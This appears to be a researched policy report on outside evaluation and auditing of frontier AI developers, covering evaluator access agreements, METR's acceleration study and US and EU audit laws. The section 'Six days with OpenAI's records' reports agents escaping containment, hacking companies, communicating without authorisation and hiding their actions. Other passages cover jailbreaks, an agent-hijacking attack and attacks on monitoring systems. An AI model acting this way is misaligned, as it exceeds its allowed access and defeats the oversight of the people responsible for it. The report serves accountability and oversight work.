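Government institutes got firmer terms. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement giving the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The agreements were voluntary, and access for testing does not by itself let the institute delay a release.

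The American institute carried out its first evaluation jointly with its British counterpart, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) each ran its own tests of the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and of the strength of its safeguards. The model completed 90% of the hacking tasks at non-expert level and 36% of those at apprentice level, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. It did worse than human experts on questions about biological research, though it sometimes beat them when it could use bioinformatics software. The testers also found jailbreaks that produced answers the safeguards should have blocked.

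Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their report on 19 November. Anthropic presumably heard the results earlier, but its customers had been using the model for four weeks before they could read the report.

OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors of o3, one of its reasoning models, received early checkpoints as well as the final release candidates. Early checkpoints give testers more time, and they can then use the final candidate to check that their results still apply.

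Some flaws take longer to find than the time available before release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how the American institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI had early access but attacked the system after its release. It found two security flaws and at first thought nobody could exploit them. After further analysis, it combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents to build an attack that worked about half the time. The attacker could control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

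In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR conduct a broader assessment, of the risk that AI agents working inside the companies would deliberately cause harm. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers one month. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR tested internal models, could read their step-by-step reasoning and wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR published. METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can't check that statement, but it is still useful because only someone who has seen the withheld material can judge whether it matters.

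METR has also reviewed the companies' written arguments that their models are safe. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which was much less favourable than the 2025 review, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. METR (2026) later issued an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with it.

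### Six days with OpenAI's records

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a software company. OpenAI then let researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and one Redwood researcher initially had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

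KJZZ reports that OpenAI's agents hacked several companies over the summer, communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to hide what they had done. Tomek Korbak, then OpenAI's main technical contact for the inquiry, credits METR with revealing the scale of the incident.

The three investigators had far more material than they could read in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability" than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, or left out key details. He also admitted that researchers lack good ways to understand what a group of AI agents is trying to do.

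This is a serious limitation in an inquiry into agents that had tried to hide their actions, because an unreliable reader is most likely to miss what someone has hidden. It matters more when an AI agent reports that there are no more incriminating messages than when it finds one, because a person can check the message it found but can't easily confirm that there are no others.

The inquiry also covered only the most famous case, the Hugging Face attack. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and alleged that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI may dispute that count, but an invited investigator can usually study only the incidents that the company agrees to share.

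### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he wanted embedded evaluators, who would work inside a company with access close to that of its staff. He wrote that the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Sam Altman promised that day that OpenAI would do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". A few days later, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

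"Employee-like" access is a vague term, because employees of the same company have access to different things. An engineer who trains models can read code that a company lawyer can't. METR suggested a better standard in October, writing that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the access of an employee "studying similar questions".

Anthropic named its first partner on 18 September. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would evaluate Anthropic's models and try to make them misbehave. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

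On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking for evaluators who were "meaningfully independent". One of its conditions was that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. A consulting firm of Accenture's size would find that hard to meet, since its other clients may well want help installing AI products. The deal also has the weakness of any audit paid for by the company being audited. But Accenture can hire far more people than any evaluation non-profit can.

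The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump signed the one-page document with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. As The National Law Review explains, each company undertakes to have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
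3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees both sets of reports and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. It does not set qualifications for auditors, rules on their independence or audit methods. Companies may choose their own auditors and need not publish the results.

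A company could therefore fulfil the accord without keeping the promises of 12 September. It could hire an accounting firm to check once a year that its monitoring software was running and to send the report directly to a committee of three directors. The directors might learn something useful, since managers couldn't easily hide a bad finding from them. But the auditor would not have worked inside the company for long, and the public would learn nothing.

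### What the two companies agreed to

People familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October, and that Anthropic had become more flexible by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew would control their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information and was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

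The companies' main worry was that evaluators might take trade secrets to a rival. The worry is reasonable because the same few organisations assess several developers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information. The negotiators considered having company employees watch the evaluators at work. That might prevent leaks, but staff would be less likely to speak openly with a colleague in the room.

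Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague. It also reports that Anthropic generally tries to share details of architecture when the stakes justify it, after internal approval. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

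METR is in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of outside evaluators. Evaluators in the top two tiers can publish without Anthropic's approval, though those in the middle tier see less than METR does. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom after that review. An evaluator that hopes to move up a tier has a reason to avoid offending Anthropic in its first report, although it is normal in business to restrict new partners at first.

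OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research and METR look for signs that models act against their developers' intentions. Transluce examines OpenAI's alignment tests for gaps, and Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

In the table, a dash marks a term missing from the accounts named above.

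| Assessor | Team and duration | Access | Payment | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; duration — | Close to that of internal risk teams, without customer data, privileged material or architecture | None; METR uses its own funds | No approval needed; redactions only in preset categories; METR may contest them publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | — | What it needs to review one chapter of a risk report | — | Anthropic must approve publication |
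| Faculty at Anthropic | Team —; funding planned for five years | More limited than METR's | Anthropic pays directly | More limited than METR's |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people; four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | — | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | — | One large training run: checkpoints, samples of the model's behaviour, monitoring records | None | — |
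| Transluce at OpenAI | — | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI approves | — | — |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | — | Model internals during training | — | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will also publish findings |

METR refuses payment from AI companies, although it accepts free access and computing credits. It can afford to do so for now because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. Helping OpenAI's engineers debug a model is useful, but it shouldn't be counted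 as an audit.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. Unlike Anthropic, a bank can't choose its examiners or send them home. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, because a team that small would spend most of its time keeping up with documents. The six evaluators, all METR employees, also can't discuss the work with METR colleagues outside the team, even those on other Anthropic projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but prevents anyone else at METR from catching the team's mistakes.

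METR's terms at Anthropic combine features of different AI Assurance Levels (AALs), the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose. Permanent desks and access to internal systems are close to AAL-3, but an AAL-3 auditor would also see the architecture.

In the most ambitious part of OpenAI's programme, Apollo will assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that tough tests don't bring out subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim depends on the fourth, because a clean record of internal use is reassuring only if the monitors would have noticed an attempt. There is reason to doubt that they would. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several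 new weaknesses. A similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in the spring also found new weaknesses.

### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

Many AI safety researchers think OpenAI has not given its outside assessors enough access. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She considers interviews important because staff can point out what an outsider has overlooked. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo, one of the assessors, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it and isn't on an approved list.

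Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and they can use a set procedure to get formal statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said the assessors had "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. There is also a practical case for the restrictions, because a team of six with four months to assess four claims has little use for the whole company's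 files, and most employees can't open them either.

That procedure matters because Apollo can't publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week in August. Apollo can report the gap if the logs show it. Without logs, OpenAI can decline to confirm the story, and Apollo may then say only that it asked, that OpenAI declined, and how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the published report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over facts that left no record, although a refusal would look bad to readers.

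The critics are right that the programme falls short of the access Altman promised. An assessor who may speak freely only to approved colleagues, and can't read the company's messages, has less access than an employee doing similar work. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord, which asks for much less, and Mowshowitz notes that the company did not mention Altman's pledge. He thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the accord, and he welcomes it as valuable work by credible assessors that OpenAI allowed voluntarily. He hopes it will lead to the access Altman promised. OpenAI calls this a first phase, and the terms of the second will be better evidence of its intentions than its statements so far.

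### Three dismissals

The dispute over access to staff was sharper because OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers around the beginning of October: Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni say the company gave their contact with outside evaluators as the reason. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking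 company secrets, which he denies doing. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

OpenAI gave a different account in a statement printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The company said that an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information, that the breach went beyond what the three had described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It added that it was completing contracts with outside assessors and that many of its researchers already worked with such organisations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an earlier Wall Street Journal report that the company accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

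No outsider can settle this, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and says it generally keeps employment matters private. According to Mowshowitz, most people outside the company who discussed the case believed the researchers, but few of them could have seen the records, so their belief is weak evidence about what happened. The two accounts are partly compatible. A researcher may have broken a rule about confidential material while doing a job that required constant contact with METR, and a company may punish a real breach more severely when the employee has been a nuisance.

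Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That has not happened. METR's report on OpenAI's monitoring came out two weeks later, and METR was among the four assessors in November. It is harder to check whether colleagues have become more guarded, which was the other fear. An employee deciding whether to tell an assessor about a fault doesn't know what the three did, but knows that they lost their jobs and that two of them blame their dealings with outsiders. Clear written rules on what staff may tell assessors would make staff less afraid to speak, even if OpenAI is right about the three.

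### METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic

The most detailed result so far of letting outsiders study a developer's internal data comes from METR's investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work on AI. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It resembled an AAL-2 audit in its length and use of internal records, but it addressed only one question. It began before Anthropic's programme of embedded evaluators and was separate from it.

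Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of the computing power used in training, measurements of how efficiently its training methods used computing power and data, staff numbers, internal surveys and counts of code. METR also conducted about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic refused to supply relevant information in a few cases. Two Anthropic researchers met the METR team often, collected data for it and gave feedback on its analysis. Mowshowitz, who quotes METR's description of all this, considers the access impressive and the redactions aggressive.

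METR's central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

METR judged overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval, presumably because it also allows for doubts about the index. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

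METR confidently ruled out growth in computing power as the explanation for the acceleration. It was less sure that AI was the main cause, but estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the old rate of progress was 1 and the new rate is 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. On this estimate, Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told it that AI mostly assisted human researchers and could not yet make very significant contributions alone to the most important parts of training.

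Anthropic employees gave much higher estimates in informal Slack polls. Those using the company's best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because one person's productivity is different from the company's progress. For example, an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait two days for an experiment to finish.

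Outsiders had tried to answer the question without inside data. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's public statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the code was as good as before and no wordier, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagreed. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress this year by only 1.15 to 1.3 times. The METR team had not expected to find substantial acceleration either, so some people evidently changed their minds because of the inside data.

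Anthropic's own estimates had been lower than METR's. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Anthropic later put the acceleration at 1.7 times in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. These figures don't all measure the same thing.

| Source | Estimate | What it measures |
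|---|---|---|
| Kwa, July | More than 2 times | A researcher's output, compared with work without coding agents |
| Anthropic's risk report, August | Less than 2 times | Speed of AI research, compared with the same work without AI |
| Haiku 5.5 document | 1.7 times | Acceleration before METR added newer, unreleased models |
| METR, November | 1.9 times | Growth of the benchmark index, compared with its earlier trend |
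| Staff polls, October | About 12 times | Employees' own estimates of their productivity |

The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 comes from the newer models, which only people inside the company had seen. The August statement is harder to excuse. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR reviewed the public risk report, a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the report covered events only up to 15 July. METR's correction came out nearly four months later, on 5 November, so readers had long been relying on outdated information about a company whose models were improving twice as fast as before.

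METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it. The company removed most of the key evidence, including the analysis of bottlenecks, meaning shortages of computing power, data or ideas that might slow progress. In the public version, METR says it saw no convincing sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but that its view changed several times during the study and it was not confident in it. The public version does not explain what changed METR's mind.

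Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. The second reason is good and would apply even to a company with no commercial interests. But both reasons lead to the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which one decided a doubtful case. Showing the full report to a government institute would address both concerns. Mowshowitz prefers a blunter suggestion that he credits to Kelsey Piper, which is for Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

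METR was allowed to disclose how much access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether a finding depended on them. The terms for METR's embedded team are better, but whether they would have preserved the evidence missing from this study depends on how broadly Anthropic interprets the preset categories.

The timing also invited suspicion, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team had some disagreement but as a whole believed the rate of improvement had doubled. An investor might take that finding as good news, even though METR meant it partly as a warning. A company about to list its shares would probably have been less willing to publish a finding that its progress had stalled, though that doesn't make METR's finding wrong.

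The study also bears on Anthropic's own safety framework, which includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report and the framework, Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. McCandlish promised a separate report on where the company stands. METR could publish its estimate without Anthropic agreeing with the conclusion, but Anthropic decides whether that estimate means the threshold has been reached.

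## What laws and bills require, and what follows a failed audit

METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. A law could instead require a company to hire an auditor, and could also attach a penalty to what the auditor finds. American legislators have found it much easier to require the audit than to attach the penalty.

Legislators took several attempts to make audits compulsory. California's SB 1047 would have made the developers of the largest models hire a third-party auditor every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it judged models by size and cost rather than by how people used them, and that it might give the public "a false sense of security". California's next bill, SB 53, at one stage required annual audits from 2030, and New York's RAISE Act originally required them too. Both sponsors dropped the audits before the final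 votes, while cutting back their bills in the face of industry opposition. The resulting laws mainly require developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out that such rules rely on documents the developers write about themselves.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois was the first state to enact a law requiring audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

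The duty applies to "large frontier developers". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the thresholds closely follow California's, which cover companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. Few companies meet both conditions. A start-up with a dangerous model and little revenue would not have to be audited.

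Illinois's AI safety law requires each covered developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor mainly checks whether the company followed its own safety framework. Homewood and colleagues would call this a compliance review rather than an adequacy review. A company that promised only to "consider" the results of a biological-weapons test could therefore pass the audit even if it released a model that did alarmingly well on that test.

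The act requires a company's framework to address catastrophic risk, mitigations, cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations and the company's internal use of its models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Omitting cybersecurity would therefore break the law, but including weak cybersecurity measures might not.

The act also has rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results, so outsiders should learn more than they do from most current assessments. Violations carry civil fines, with a separate limit for repeat violations. In New York's law, one of the models for the Illinois act, the limits are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act doesn't require an audit before release, so an annual audit may come many months after a model goes on sale.

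Anthropic and OpenAI took part in the negotiations over the Illinois bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Their involvement probably made the bill easier to pass, but it also means that two of the companies facing audits helped decide what auditors would check.

### A warning from New York City

New York City has enforced an audit law for hiring software since July 2023, with poor results. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use software to score or screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 0.5. The law sets no minimum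 ratio, so an employer can post that result and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the audit reports and candidate notices that New York City's Local Law 144 requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Nobody could tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer with an embarrassing audit result could therefore conclude that it had never needed an audit.

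Fines under the law start at $500. New York City relied on complaints to enforce it and received two in the first two years, according to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, but the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17.

Illinois avoids the worst of these problems because computing power and revenue determine who is covered, and the companies that train the largest models are well known. But it sets no minimum safety standard for models either. It will also need officials who read the audits closely enough to notice a bad one, since few members of the public could recognise a missing safeguard and complain about it.

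### The European rules

Regulators in the European Union have much more power over a model than those in Illinois, but EU law gives outside auditors a less certain role. The EU's AI Act puts special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This category includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, unless the provider can show otherwise. Providers must test these models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but the Act does not require them to use outside testers.

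The safety chapter of the Code of Practice provides for independent testing. Outside experts drafted the code, and the European Commission endorsed it in 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily and can then rely on it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance some other way.

With two exceptions, signatories commit to having "adequately qualified" independent evaluators test a new model for systemic risks, in addition to the company's own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and suitable information security.

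A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. Broadly, this means the new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks or create new kinds of risk. The exception seems reasonable because a developer's most capable new model would rarely qualify.

The other exception applies when a company searches early for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The code's example of such a search is a public call lasting 20 business days. The company may then go ahead without an evaluator, but has to allow for the extra uncertainty. This makes sense while there are so few evaluators. But a company could offer terms so bad that no good evaluator would accept them, and the Commission's AI Office would then have to decide whether the search had been genuine.

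Under the code, a company should release a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. It reports that judgment to the AI Office but doesn't need the office's approval before release.

The Commission's own powers are stronger. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating a model itself or appointing independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the source code. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

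The AI Act also requires "high-risk" systems, such as some hiring tools and medical devices, to pass an assessment before sale. The Future of Life Institute based its 2023 brief on this procedure, but a general-purpose model doesn't have to pass it to go on the market.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require both kinds of review that Homewood and colleagues describe. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. A "large" developer would need a compliance audit every year, and a "very large" one would also need a review of whether its safeguards were adequate. Both categories cover companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. To count as large, a company must also have over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. For very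 large developers, those thresholds rise to $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending.

The compliance auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. A firm that had once hired a suitable consultant could arguably meet this condition. The auditor would not need a licence. The developer could pay the auditor, but the fee could not depend on the result, and neither could have a financial interest in the other.

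This auditor would get access to all the staff, records and systems reasonably necessary for the audit. But the developer could restrict note-taking and copying to protect its secrets. An auditor without notes may struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputes, and nobody else could check the auditor's work.

The more ambitious adequacy review would require a very large developer to retain a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether the developer achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of certain kinds. Mitigation is acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

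This turns the risk-benefit reading of "safe" into a legal test, which could allow a lot of danger. A model with a 1-in-100 chance of killing a million people would cause 10,000 expected deaths. American regulators value preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so the expected loss would be $130 billion. The model could pass if its anticipated benefits exceeded that, even though no nuclear reactor with such a risk would get a licence.

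A very useful model could also pass even if its developer had left out a cheap safeguard, because the test compares benefits only with the risk that remains. The British rule that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable would not allow that omission. An IVO might still recommend the safeguard, but a developer with a favorable estimate of benefits could reply that it already met the standard. Developers would also supply much of the evidence on benefits, and they have reason to be optimistic.

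Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the bill leaves developers to weigh the costs and benefits of releasing a high-risk model. An IVO would review the developer's judgment, but the group is right that the developer decides whether to release the model, as the bill's procedure after a bad review shows.

The IVO would send a report at least every six months to the developer and, at the same time, to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about the faults, and the IVO would have seven more days to judge whether that was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send its response and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted version of the report, but it could keep the model on sale throughout the process.

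If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to report that within seven days. This partly addresses the problem of findings that remain in place after the system they describe has changed. The reviews would also cover models a company uses only internally, which the Future of Life Institute's pre-release certificate would not have covered.

Fines under the July text could reach $1 million a day for each violation. They would apply, for example, to a very large developer that refused an IVO access or failed to respond to its report, but the text does not expressly apply them to one that left a serious fault uncorrected. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might close this gap, though that requirement appears in a list about licensing IVOs. A company that broke its own framework could face the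 daily fine directly, so a developer with a demanding framework could face greater legal risk than one whose framework met the minimum requirements and promised little else.

Under the bill's separate emergency procedure, an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. The Future of Life Institute's brief put the burden of proof on the developer instead.

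"Imminent" may be a lower bar than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. If that means only the risk has to be close, and not the disaster itself, the Secretary wouldn't have to wait until an attack was about to happen. A court might read the word more strictly.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum analysis of the bill, observes that the government would learn about far more than it could act on. Loss of control of a model would be reportable even if nobody was harmed, so an official could receive many reports of small escapes without having the evidence for an emergency order against any of the models.

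The Under Secretary would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless the IVO had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception gives IVOs a good reason to put every serious fault in writing. The bill would also protect IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Few firms would take the work if one honest mistake could bankrupt them, but the protection removes a reason to be careful. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, which supports the bill, developers would choose their own IVOs, so IVOs would still be under pressure to please their clients.

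OpenAI supports part of this approach. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes a blueprint the company published in June 2026 for a federal framework based on state laws, including SB 315, which would extend annual compliance audits nationwide. The blueprint leaves out the licensing of auditors, as Fathom complained, so developers would have more say over who audits them than the FRONTIER Act allows.

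The bill has not become law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, Trahan outlined substantial revisions on 19 November that would let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte. The full text had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again.

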